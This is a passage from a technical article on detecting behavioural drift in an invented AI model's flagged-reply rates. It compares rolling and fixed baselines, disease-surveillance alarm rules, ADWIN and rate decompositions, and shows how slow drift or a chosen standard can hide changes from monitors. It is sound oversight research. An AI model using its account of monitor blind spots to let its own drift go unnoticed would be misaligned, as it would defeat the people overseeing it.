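where each $n$ is the number of interactions in that window. Suppose from here on that the provider scores 10,000 of the invented assistant's interactions a week, in the ordinary mix of 6,000 coding, 3,000 writing and 1,000 advice. For advice, with its flagged rate of 10%, comparing one week with the week before gives a typical chance difference of 1.3 percentage points. A four-week baseline reduces it to 1.1 and a twelve-week baseline to 1.0. Beyond that, almost all the noise comes from the current week, so still more history hardly helps.

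Lengthening the current window to four weeks as well reduces the noise to 0.7 points but delays detection. One week after a sudden rise, three quarters of the window still predates it, so the comparison shows only a quarter of the change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of detection methods, describes the same trade-off, in which large windows can miss rapid changes and small ones can miss gradual changes.

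### Two changes that a rolling baseline hides

Suppose the flagged rate on writing starts at 3% and climbs by 0.1 points a week. The mean of the previous four weeks is then 0.25 points below the current week's rate, however long the climb lasts. With 3,000 writing interactions a week, chance alone typically moves the rate by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so no single week stands out. After 20 weeks the rate is 5%, 2 points above a fixed baseline of 3%, and reviewers are flagging 150 writing replies a week instead of 90.

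A sudden change is easy to see at first, but a rolling baseline gradually absorbs it. Suppose each week's flagged rate on coding is compared with the mean of the previous four weeks, and an edit raises the rate from 1% to 2% overnight. In the first week, the rate is 1 point above the baseline. In the second, the baseline includes one week with the fault, so the excess falls to 0.75 points. It then falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0 over the next three weeks. An alarm with a threshold of 0.6 points would sound for two weeks and stop in the third, even though the fault remained. If an engineer reversed the edit in the sixth week, the rate would drop 1 point below the baseline, and the return to normal would look unusual.

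In both cases, the data used to define normal behaviour already include the change being tested for, a problem called *baseline contamination*. The table shows how far the current rate would be above several baselines, ignoring chance variation.

| Baseline | Slow climb, week 20 | Sudden rise, weeks 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous four weeks | 0.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
| Four weeks, after a one-week gap | 0.35 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 |
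| Previous four weeks without an alarm | 0.25 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Expanding, from four weeks before the change | 1.17 | 1, 0.8, 0.67, 0.57, 0.5 |
| Fixed, the four weeks before the change | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Leaving out the weeks that raised an alarm solves the second problem but not the first, because the slow climb never raises an alarm. A gap between the baseline and the current window delays a sudden change from entering the baseline and slightly increases the excess from a slow climb. If $g$ weeks separate an $L$-week baseline from the current week, a climb of $s$ points a week produces an excess of $s\,(g + (L+1)/2)$. Even a four-week gap would raise the excess on writing to only 0.65 points.

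### Gaps and seasons in disease surveillance

Public health agencies face a similar problem when they monitor daily symptom counts for signs of an outbreak. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules of the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which the US Centers for Disease Control adopted as its standard after September 2001. Its C1 rule takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above that mean. C2 does the same with the seven days from three to nine days ago, which leaves a two-day gap before today.

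The gap matters because a contaminated day raises the baseline's standard deviation as well as its mean. Suppose reviewers flag 13 and 15 of the assistant's advice replies on alternate days, until an edit raises the number to 28 a day from Monday. On Monday both rules give a score of about 13, far above the threshold of 3. On Tuesday, C1's baseline consists of six ordinary days and Monday, with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 5.4, so the score is only 2.2 and the alarm stops. C2's alarm continues until Thursday, when Monday enters its baseline.

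A larger fault would not have kept C1's alarm going. If the count jumps and then stays level, C1's score on the second day cannot exceed $6/\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.3, however large the jump. Anyone who uses C1 therefore has to treat a one-day alarm as a possible sign of a lasting change.

The same rules work on weekly data. *FluBreaks*, which looked for flu epidemics in Google search data, used the previous four weeks as C1's baseline and moved that baseline back one week for C2. Microsoft's product also leaves a gap by default in rolling comparisons, equal in length to the current window.

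Short baselines don't account for the season, and adjusting them for the day of the week has had mixed results. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* used a variant of EARS that puts weekdays in one series and weekends and holidays in another. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* describes how analysts in New York City tested that separation on emergency visits. Neither the separation nor baselines of 14 or 28 days made much difference, and the analysts kept an adjustment for the total number of visits instead. A provider can test calendar matching on its own records. Whatever the result, it should compare rates of flagged replies, because counts rise with traffic.

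The Farrington method deals with seasons by using much more history. Its current version, Farrington Flexible, is the automated system of the UK Health Security Agency. It works roughly as follows:

1. It fits a model to about five years of weekly counts, with a long-term trend and a seasonal pattern that divides the year into ten periods. The expected count for a week therefore draws on comparable weeks in earlier years.
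2. It checks how far each past week stood from the model's expectation, measured against normal variation. If this residual is above 2.58, the week probably belonged to an outbreak and receives less weight.
3. It fits the model again with these weights, predicts the current week's count and raises an alarm if the actual count is above an upper limit.

According to *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, the reduced weight is the inverse of the squared residual, so a week with a residual of 5 gets a twenty-fifth of its usual weight. This removes most of the influence of an old outbreak, even one that nobody recognised at the time. The method depends on outbreaks being short, because if most of the baseline weeks are high, the high level becomes the model's estimate of normal.

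Noufaily and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data that imitated 16 kinds of health record, with outbreaks added. Among the versions that raised no alarm on more than 90% of days without an outbreak, Farrington Flexible identified the largest share of outbreak days. RAMMIE, another regression method that adjusts for weekdays, months and holidays, was the most likely to detect an outbreak and typically did so two or three days earlier. The EARS rules were not the best on any of these measures, but they remain useful when there is little history.

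An AI provider usually has little history for any one version of its system, and five years of records would cover many models. Even in disease surveillance, *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, a 2023 review, advises against adding more years, because methods of collecting and reporting data change. A provider can still use past years to predict changes in the task mix, such as the growth in tax questions before a deadline, and use only recent weeks as the baseline for behaviour within each task.

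Including Farrington's long-term trend in a drift monitor would also be a mistake. If the flagged rate on writing has climbed for months, a statistical model with a trend term predicts further climbing, so it shows no excess when the rate keeps rising at the same pace. Epidemiologists include the trend because they are looking for outbreaks on top of it, but for an AI provider the trend may be the drift the monitor is meant to detect.

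### A second baseline, and when to restart

The most dependable way to detect slow drift is to use a fixed baseline alongside a rolling one. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a system that looks for attacks on quantum communication links, compares recent measurements with both the period just before and the original calibration. An attack that builds up slowly enough can go undetected in the rolling comparison, but it eventually shows up in the fixed one. *Q-TRACE* includes the rolling comparison because harmless ageing of the equipment also moves measurements further from the original calibration, which makes real attacks harder to distinguish.

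A second rolling baseline is a weaker substitute. The monitor at Target compares each run with the previous seven days to find sudden changes, and the last seven days with the last 30 to find gradual ones. The midpoints of the 7-day and 30-day periods are only 11.5 days apart. The monitor's lowest threshold for gradual change is a 10-point rise in the share of low scores, so the share would have to climb steadily by about 6 points a week to reach it. Nesen and colleagues call the thresholds initial choices and have not yet measured the monitor's delay or false alarm rate. They recommend rescoring a fixed calibration set as well.

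Another remedy is to stop the baseline from following a change. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) describes a "sticky floor", a slow average that updates only while a faster average stays close to it. During a lasting change, the slow average freezes at its old level. Unlike leaving out alarm weeks, this method can react to a difference too small to raise an alarm. However, if the allowed gap between the two averages is narrow, chance variation would also freeze the baseline.

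Any baseline that can freeze needs a way to restart, or an intended improvement will keep raising alarms. When the provider releases a new version, it should first compare that version with the weeks just before the release to see what the release changed, then start a new baseline. The monitor at Target raises no drift alarms until it has three days of history for a new judge or recommendation strategy. *MI9* (2025), a proposed system for supervising AI agents, takes its starting baseline from agents with similar goals where it can, and otherwise starts with cautious thresholds.

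The original fixed baseline should remain in use after every restart. If five releases each raise the flagged rate on writing by 0.4 points, each rise is about the size of chance variation in a single week, but together they add 2 points.

### Letting the data choose the length

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) describes ADWIN, a method that does not require choosing a window length in advance. ADWIN adds each new result to a window of recent results, then tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, ADWIN reports a change and drops the oldest data until the difference is gone. The window therefore grows while behaviour is steady and shrinks after a change.

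In the basic version, the difference has to exceed

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of results in the older and newer parts, $n$ is their total, and $\delta$ sets the tolerance for false alarms. The formula makes no assumption about how variable the results are, so its threshold is far too high for rare events. With four weeks of coding interactions at 1%, one week at 2%, and $\delta = 0.01$, the threshold is about 4 percentage points. It would never fall below about 2 points however long the fault lasted, so the basic version would never detect the 1-point rise. A version that uses the observed variance would detect it within two weeks.

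ADWIN also handles the slow climb better than a four-week baseline, because its window keeps growing until the difference becomes clear. After ten weeks of the climb in writing, the newer five weeks average 0.5 points above the older five. After 20 weeks, the newer ten average 1 point above the older ten. Over the same period, the difference between the halves that typically arises by chance falls from 0.21 to 0.16 points.

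Once ADWIN has detected a change and dropped the older data, though, it compares new data only with data from after the change. It reports a lasting fault once, and the fault then becomes part of the baseline, so the provider needs to keep the report and a separate, fixed baseline until somebody has explained the change. Like any method that tracks an average, ADWIN also doesn't show why the average moved.

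### Rolling baselines and a changing task mix

A rolling baseline can hide mix shift without correcting for it, since last month's tasks usually resemble this month's. When the phone app launched in the earlier example, the overall flagged rate rose by 1.8 points with no change in behaviour. If users had taken up the app evenly over 20 weeks, the rate would have climbed by 0.09 points a week. It would never have been more than 0.23 points above the average for the previous four weeks, whereas a fixed baseline would have shown the full rise.

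The rolling baseline does not help if the app's users arrive in a single week. The overall rate is 1.8 points above that of the previous four weeks in the first week, then 1.35, 0.9 and 0.45 points above in the next three. These differences are misleading, and they disappear only because the new mix has filled the baseline. A rolling baseline reduces every slow change, whether it comes from tasks or from behaviour, which is why the slow mix shift and the slow climb in writing both looked harmless.

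Comparing each stratum with its own past removes the error in both cases, as long as the requests within each stratum stay alike. If they change, a rolling baseline gives some extra protection. In the earlier example, a growing share of people in distress raised the flagged rate on advice from 10% to 15%. If that rise were spread evenly over 20 weeks, the rate would be at most 0.63 points above a four-week rolling baseline, compared with 5 points above a fixed one. An alarm from the fixed baseline alone is therefore a reason to check both the requests and the system for changes.

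### Tests of adaptive baselines

Researchers have begun to use moving baselines for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, Shukla (2025) converts each measurement to its distance from a rolling mean, in standard deviations. The method combines related measurements into scores, compares each score with a moving average that gives recent values more weight, and also checks for unusual combinations of scores. In simulations in which agents departed from their instructions, it detected the change in 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 for fixed thresholds, and its false alarm rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5%. Without the check for unusual combinations, detection took 9.8 seconds, so the moving average accounted for less than half of the gain in speed.

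*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a promising sign that monitors can detect drift in agents. But detection delays of a few seconds are weak evidence about drift over weeks, and there is reason to doubt that the method would catch a slow, steady climb. Such a climb stays at a constant distance from its rolling mean, so the standardised score settles at a constant value. The moving average then catches up with the score, and the difference between them shrinks towards zero. Shukla also simulated gradual drift and found shorter delays than with the moving average alone, but did not test changes that take months.

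Richard and colleagues add that an agent's baseline should depend on the kind of situation it faces and on what it has stored in memory. *MI9* similarly ties the baseline to the agent's current goal, so that a legitimate change of goal does not trigger an alarm. Both proposals in effect keep a separate baseline for each stratum.

The most direct comparison of fixed and moving baselines comes from industrial equipment. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 15 combinations of an attack detector and a dataset, mostly from water plants. The moving baseline was a 12-hour window that ended an hour before the present and updated every hour except when alarms were frequent. They scored each baseline by the chance that a random moment during an attack looked more abnormal than a random normal moment, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

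The fixed and moving baselines had nearly equal average scores, 0.751 and 0.759, but updating the baseline had large effects in both directions. In eight combinations the original baseline still described the recordings well, and updating it lowered the score in all eight, in one case from 0.887 to 0.518. Updating helped in four of the other seven. Updating the baseline in only those seven combinations would have given an average of 0.809.

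One of the attacks lasted ten hours, almost as long as the moving baseline. For one detector, updating every hour regardless of alarms lowered the score from 0.814 to 0.771. Pausing updates during alarms raised it to 0.802, but the pause did not protect every detector.

Shi and colleagues chose when to update the baseline by checking whether readings stayed far above the old one for most of a recording. The check needs no record of which moments were attacks, but it uses the whole recording, so an operator could not have applied it during the recording. It also transferred poorly to short chemical batches, where updating helped in only 5 of the 17 cases in which the check indicated an update. For an AI assistant, the check would be risky on its own, since lasting drift would also keep the scores far from the old baseline. Before updating, a provider would need another reason to accept the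 new level as normal, such as a release whose effects it had already examined.

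## Separating the task-mix part of a change from the behavioural part

Once an analyst has chosen a baseline window, they have task shares and flagged rates for two periods. They compare the two periods within each stratum, compute what the overall rate would have been if the task mix had stayed the same, and then divide the observed change in the overall rate into a *mix effect*, from the changed shares, and a *behaviour effect*, from the changed rates.

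In a third case, the company behind the invented assistant launches its phone app, so advice grows from 10% to 30% of interactions and coding shrinks from 60% to 40%. In the same month, an engineer edits the system prompt to make the assistant sound warmer. The flagged rate on advice rises from 10% to 13%, and the rates on the other two kinds of task stay the same.

| Task | Baseline share | Current share | Baseline rate | Current rate | Change in rate |
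|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 40% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Writing | 30% | 30% | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Advice | 10% | 30% | 10% | 13% | +3 points |
| Overall | 100% | 100% | 2.5% | 5.2% | +2.7 points |

The last column shows that the system behaves differently, and on which task. If each window is one week of 10,000 interactions, the difference on advice typically varies by about 1.1 points by chance, so a 3-point rise is unlikely to be noise. The column does not show how much of the 2.7-point rise in the overall rate the company should attribute to the edit.

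### Holding the mix constant

*Direct standardisation* applies the rates from each period to the same set of shares:

$$R^{\text{std}} = \sum_k s_k \, r_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of task $k$ in a *standard* mix the analyst chooses, and $r_k$ is the rate observed in the period under test. With the baseline mix as the standard, the current month's standardised rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.1 × 13% = 2.8%. The baseline rate is 2.5%, so the change in behaviour adds 0.3 percentage points at the baseline mix.

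Statisticians have used this calculation since the 1840s, mostly on death rates. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace it to the actuary Neison, who objected to comparing the average age at death in districts whose inhabitants differed in age and worked out this alternative. The correction can reverse a trend. According to Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, the unadjusted US death rate rose from 852 to 880 per 100,000 between 1979 and 1995, while the rate standardised to the age distribution of 1940 fell from 577 to 504. The population had aged, but the risk of dying at a given age had mostly gone down.

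*Indirect standardisation* instead applies the baseline rates to the current mix. The old behaviour would have produced a rate of 4.3% on that mix, and the observed rate of 5.2% is 1.21 times as high. The analyst needs the current task shares and the total number of flags to calculate this ratio, but not the number of flags on each task, so the method is useful when reviewers' flags arrive without task labels.

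However, each month's ratio depends on that month's mix. If the app's users left and the old mix came back while advice stayed at 13%, the ratio would fall from 1.21 to 1.12 with no change in behaviour. Keiding and Clayton note that the statistician Yule pointed out this fault in 1934 for comparisons among several populations. To compare a series of months, an analyst should therefore use direct standardisation.

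### Kitagawa's decomposition

Let $w$ and $r$ be the shares and rates, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the current window. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k w_{0k} r_{1k}$, the current rates at the baseline mix, splits the overall change exactly:

$$R_1 - R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_k w_{0k}\,(r_{1k}-r_{0k})}_{\text{behaviour effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (w_{1k}-w_{0k})\,r_{1k}}_{\text{mix effect}}$$

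In the third case, the change of 2.7 splits into 0.3 + 2.4. An analyst could just as well add and subtract $\sum_k w_{1k} r_{0k}$, the baseline rates at the current mix. The behaviour effect then uses the current shares, and the split becomes 0.9 + 1.8.

The two behaviour effects differ by 0.6 points because advice became both more common and more likely to be flagged. Neither the app nor the edit alone would have produced these extra flags. Advice gained an extra 20% of interactions, each with a 3-point higher risk of being flagged, and 20% of 3 points is 0.6.

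In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a version that treats the two periods alike by averaging them:

$$R_1 - R_0 = \sum_k \frac{w_{0k}+w_{1k}}{2}\,(r_{1k}-r_{0k}) + \sum_k \frac{r_{0k}+r_{1k}}{2}\,(w_{1k}-w_{0k})$$

Multiplying out the brackets cancels every mixed term and leaves $\sum_k (w_{1k}r_{1k} - w_{0k}r_{0k})$, so the two effects add up to the whole change. The averaged share of advice is 20%, which gives a behaviour effect of 0.6 points and a mix effect of 2.1 points. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version that reports the joint term separately. For the assistant, this version gives 0.3 points for behaviour, 1.8 for the mix and 0.6 for the joint term.

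Economists call the regression form the *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, after two authors who independently published it in 1973 to study wage gaps. It fits a separate regression to each group, then splits the difference in average outcomes into a part from the groups' characteristics and a part from the regression coefficients. For the assistant, the regressions could predict a flag from the task, the request's length and its language together. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods give the same result when the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is categorical, and the regression is ordinary least squares. They also point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the shares and rates, not individual records. A provider could therefore publish these in two short columns each month, and an outsider could check the split without reading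 anyone's conversations.

A decomposition does not measure how well the task predicts a flag. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives an example in which race may strongly predict poverty in any one year even though a change in racial composition explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, the assistant's mix effect is zero in any month when the shares stay constant, however much the three rates differ. Kitagawa warned, in a passage that Oaxaca and Sierminska quote in an earlier version of their 2023 article, that unlike with variance in a regression, adding variables does not explain more and more of a difference between two rates. Adding request length to the task labels could make the mix effect larger or smaller.

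Analysts should also avoid dividing the mix effect among tasks. Coding has the lowest rate of the three tasks, so the fall in its share raised the overall rate, but Kitagawa's formula counts that fall as a contribution of −0.2 points. If the analyst first subtracts the midpoint of the two overall rates (3.85%) from each task's rate, coding contributes +0.57 points and advice +1.53. The total is still 2.1 points because the changes in share add up to zero, but each task's contribution depends on what the analyst subtracts.

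### Which split to report

The behaviour effect in the third case is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 points, depending on the shares.

| Shares used | Behaviour effect | Mix effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | 2.4 | How much worse would the system be on the work it used to get? |
| Average of both | 0.6 | 2.1 | How much of the rise belongs to behaviour if neither period is the reference? |
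| Current | 0.9 | 1.8 | How many of this month's flags would the old behaviour have avoided? |

All three are correct. An engineer deciding whether to reverse the edit needs the figure at current shares, because it shows that reversing the edit would prevent 90 flagged replies per 10,000 interactions with the current task mix. A chart that tracks the system over many months needs constant shares. With current shares, the effect would keep growing if the mix kept moving towards advice, even if nobody changed the system again. The averaged version suits a one-off explanation of why a number changed, because swapping the two periods changes only its sign. However, its mix of 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% advice may not match the mix in any actual month.

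The standard for a long-running chart is a convention. Ahmad, Boschi-Pinto and colleagues (2001), who proposed a world standard population for the World Health Organization, wrote that there is "no conceptual justification for choosing one standard over another". But the choice affects the result. US death rates fell by 12.6% between 1979 and 1995 with the 1940 population as the standard, and by 9.2% with the 2000 population, because death rates fell less among the old, who have more weight in the later population. The assistant's figures differ by a factor of three, so a company could make an edit look minor or serious through its choice of standard. An analyst should choose the shares before looking at the scores and report them with the result.

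### Opposite changes that cancel

A standardised rate is still an average, so a rise in one stratum can offset a fall in another. Suppose the edit that raised the advice rate to 13% also lowered the coding rate from 1% to 0.5%. At baseline shares, the standardised rate is 0.3% + 0.9% + 1.3% = 2.5%, the same as before. Per 10,000 interactions, the assistant gives 30 fewer bad answers to programmers and 30 more to people seeking advice.

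Whether the system looks better or worse can depend on which task shares are used as the standard. If the coding rate fell to 0.4%, the system would look slightly better than before at baseline shares (2.44% against 2.5%) and clearly worse at current shares (4.96% against 4.3%). Anderson and Rosenberg explain that the choice of standard matters little when the rates move roughly in parallel, but can determine the result when they don't.

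They found a real example in US cancer deaths. Between 1979 and 1995, the death rate fell by 33% among people under 25 and rose by 15% among those aged 65 and over, while the age-adjusted rate only went from 130.8 to 129.9 per 100,000. They advise publishing the rate for each age group alongside the adjusted rate whenever the groups' trends diverge.

Averaging also makes a change in one task harder to detect, because it adds noise from the others. With 10,000 interactions in each of the two weeks, the behaviour effect of 0.3 points at baseline shares is about 1.4 times the difference that chance typically produces, while the 3-point rise on advice is about 2.7 times the difference typical for that task. An analyst who saw only the standardised rate might well dismiss the edit's effect, so the per-task rates have to accompany it.

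### Tasks missing from one period

After leaving out any task that occurs in only one of the periods, the analyst has to rescale the shares of the remaining tasks so that they add up to 100% in each period.

Leaving out the rescaling produces false results. If nobody asked for advice one month, the baseline shares of coding and writing would total only 90%, and the standardised rate would be 1.5%, an apparent improvement on 2.5%. Dividing by 0.9 gives 1.67%, the same as the baseline rate on those two tasks, so behaviour has not changed.

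A new task adds a separate term. Suppose the phone app also creates images. Image creation makes up 10% of current interactions and has a flagged rate of 6%, while the other tasks keep their proportions from the third case. The overall rate is then 5.28%. Of the 2.78-point rise, 2.7 points come from the shared tasks and split as before. The other 0.08 comes from adding image creation, which has a slightly higher flagged rate than the other tasks' average.

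As strata get finer, more of them are empty. *Direct risk standardisation*, a study of 146 English hospitals, found that every hospital had no patients with some combinations of characteristics, so the weights in use never added up to 1 and often came to less than 0.8. The study proposes standardising on each patient's predicted risk of death, which can group patients who differ in other respects. Two of the eight hospitals with the worst results under the conventional method were not among the worst 40 under the new one. AI providers may increasingly face a similar problem. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common work tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations in three months, which leaves more of the traffic in rarer tasks.

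### Weighting towards what the periods share

Dropping a task that is absent from one period but keeping one with five examples is a crude rule. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, replace it with a gradual one. They compare behaviour on a *shared distribution*, a constructed mix that gives the most weight to inputs common in both periods:

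$$s_k \propto \frac{w_{0k}\,w_{1k}}{w_{0k}+w_{1k}}$$

The weight is zero for a task missing from either period and small for one that is rare in either. For the third case, the formula gives about 52% coding, 32% writing and 16% advice. The overall change then has three parts:

$$R_1-R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_k (s_k-w_{0k})\,r_{0k}}_{\text{baseline mix to shared mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k s_k\,(r_{1k}-r_{0k})}_{\text{behaviour}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (w_{1k}-s_k)\,r_{1k}}_{\text{shared mix to current mix}}$$

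The three parts are 0.60, 0.48 and 1.62 points. The middle part is the behaviour effect. It falls between the values calculated with baseline shares and with current shares, because the shared mix has more advice than the baseline and less than the current month. The first and last parts both belong to the mix, and Cai and colleagues warn that the division between them can be somewhat arbitrary. A task that is new in the current month, such as images, contributes only to the last part.

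Cai and colleagues designed the method for prediction models, whose inputs usually have many features and no ready-made strata. They estimate the weights in these steps:

1. Pool the inputs from both periods and train a classifier to tell which period each came from.
2. Give each baseline input a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from the current period, and each current input the probability that it came from the baseline. If the periods supplied different numbers of inputs, correct the probabilities for that.
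3. Take the weighted average score in each period. The difference between the two is the behaviour effect.

An input that the classifier can confidently assign to one period gets little weight, because the other period has few like it. With equal numbers of requests from the assistant's two months, an ideal classifier that knew only the task would give baseline coding requests a 40% probability of coming from the current month, writing requests 50% and advice requests 75%. Weighting the baseline shares by these probabilities reproduces the mix of 52% coding, 32% writing and 16% advice. The classifier is unnecessary for three tasks, but the same steps work with any description of the request.

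The behaviour term can include differences in mix that the data doesn't record. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person had a job, using census data from West Virginia from which they had deliberately left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between people's characteristics and their employment. After they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland was 70%. Without education in the data, the decomposition had counted a difference in who lived in the two states as a difference in how the same people fared.

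### Searching for the group that got worse

An analyst can inspect three strata by eye, but not every combination of task, language, request length and user type. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a set of statistical tests for finding badly affected subgroups. The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup worth finding and the smallest loss of performance worth acting on. If these minimums are 5% of interactions and 2 points, for example, advice in the third case would qualify, even though the behaviour effect at baseline shares is only 0.3 points.

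SHIFT tests separately whether performance fell by more than the tolerance in any large enough subgroup because its inputs changed, and whether it did so in any because outcomes changed for the same inputs. It uses one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it. Searching and testing on the same records would produce false discoveries, since some subgroup always looks bad by luck. If either test finds a subgroup, a second stage checks whether a change in only a few variables could explain the loss.

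Singh and colleagues simulated shifts that affected one subgroup, with 8,000 records from each of two settings. SHIFT detected a change in outcomes in 56% of the simulated datasets, compared with 26% and 6% for two general kernel-based tests. It detected a change in inputs in 94%, compared with 0% and 46% for the same two tests. Because SHIFT missed nearly half of the outcome changes, which are the ones that correspond to behavioural drift, a negative result is weak evidence that no group is affected.

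They also applied it to two real models:

| Model | Average loss of accuracy | Loss in a subgroup SHIFT found | Subgroup's share of the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 13.7% | 19.4% | 50.6% |
| Hospital readmission, academic to safety-net hospital | 6.1% | 15.4% | 41.8% |

In the insurance study, Singh and colleagues updated the model only for the affected subgroup and the demographic variables that SHIFT had picked out. The updated model scored 74.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 73.0 after retraining for everyone and 69.2 before any change. The uncertainty ranges for 74.8 and 73.0 overlap.

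In the readmission study, SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both kinds of loss, which suggested that the variable's meaning had changed. Singh and colleagues then found that the two hospitals' data recorded these visits differently. After they corrected this, the loss from changed inputs was no longer statistically significant. An AI provider that changes how it logs sessions could produce the same kind of false result, so when a search finds a subgroup, that is a reason to check the records before changing the system.

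### When the label stays the same and the work changes

All the methods so far share the problem shown by the earlier example of advice requests from people in serious distress. If the requests under a task label become harder, these methods count the resulting rise as a change in behaviour. This is the main objection to splitting a change by task.

Health researchers have argued for years about how to make this kind of adjustment, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are. A *hospital standardised mortality ratio* divides a hospital's actual deaths by the number expected if its patients had died at national rates for their age, diagnosis and other characteristics. The result is scaled so that 100 is average. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, credit Nicholl with pointing out that such an adjustment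 can make a comparison worse if a characteristic does not carry the same risk at every hospital. The *constant risk fallacy* is the mistaken assumption that it does.

In their example, two hospitals have identical patients, identical care and 1,500 deaths each. One under-records its patients' other illnesses, so its patients look healthier than they are and the formula gives only 743 expected deaths. The ratios are 100 and 202, although the unadjusted comparison of 1,500 against 1,500 was fair.

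A faulty task labeller would do the same to the assistant. Suppose neither the mix nor the behaviour changes, but a new version of the labeller marks half of all advice requests as writing. The rate expected from the baseline task rates falls from 2.5% to 2.15%, and the unchanged assistant appears to perform 16% worse than expected. Using the same version of the labeller throughout prevents this.

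The fallacy can also arise without any recording error. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some hospitals admit many "walking wounded" as emergencies, so their emergency patients are at lower risk on average. Mohammed and colleagues tested whether risk factors had different effects across four English hospitals. Sex and deprivation carried much the same risk in all four, but being an emergency admission raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the national formula allowed for, depending on the hospital and year. The share of emergency patients who went home the same day ranged from about 10% to 20%, which suggests that admission policies explained part of this variation.

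Unequal risk can also be a sign of worse care, and Mohammed and colleagues conclude that no statistical method separates the explanations, so somebody has to investigate. An analyst of drift has the same difficulty when a rise is confined to advice requests. Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether a patient's recorded value would change at a different hospital. For the assistant, the equivalent question is whether the same request would get the same label in both months. It would if the labeller stays constant and reads only the request, but the typical advice request can still change between the months.

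There is good evidence that the tasks under a single label change over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, sorted into nine kinds of work. The mix shifted a good deal, with the share of sessions spent fixing broken code falling from 33% to 19%. Anthropic estimated the value of each session from what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The value of the typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months. It also rose within almost every kind of work, by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it.

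An analyst who compared "fixing" in October with "fixing" in April would therefore have compared cheaper jobs with more expensive ones. If the more expensive jobs are also harder, an unchanged system would look worse in April, and an improved one might look the same as before. Price is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, and Anthropic calls the price estimates coarse. Its classifiers also read the whole transcript, so if Claude did more in each session, that could have raised the estimated value, and some of the 25% may be a change in behaviour.

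### Testing whether harder work explains the rise

An analyst can look for the missing variable by splitting the strata further. Keiding and Clayton describe how the Danish statistician Westergaard did this in 1882 when he studied deaths among doctors. National death rates for the doctors' ages gave an expected 301 deaths, but 341 died, so medicine seemed an unhealthy profession. Many of the doctors lived in Copenhagen and other towns, where death rates were higher. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and the doctors seemed fairly healthy. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changed the result.

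His rule is a useful check, but it covers only the variables that somebody has recorded. Dividing the cases into more groups also leaves fewer in each. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of outcomes at birth, points out that further division produces more false signals because there are more groups to test. That study used only two groups, first-time mothers and the rest.

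Measuring difficulty directly avoids some of this. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* adjusts hospital death rates using routine blood test results instead of diagnostic labels. Two hospitals may name the same patient's condition differently, but they should get similar blood results. For an AI assistant, the equivalent is a measurement taken from the request alone, such as the number of files a programmer attaches or the number of conditions the answer has to meet.

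Analysts can combine several such measurements by training a model on baseline requests to predict whether the reply will be flagged. They then group requests from both periods into bands of predicted risk and compare the flagged rates within each band. If advice at the same predicted risk has a higher flagged rate in the current month, the measured difficulty does not account for the rise. The predictive model needs regular checks because it was trained only on the kinds of difficulty that occurred in the baseline.

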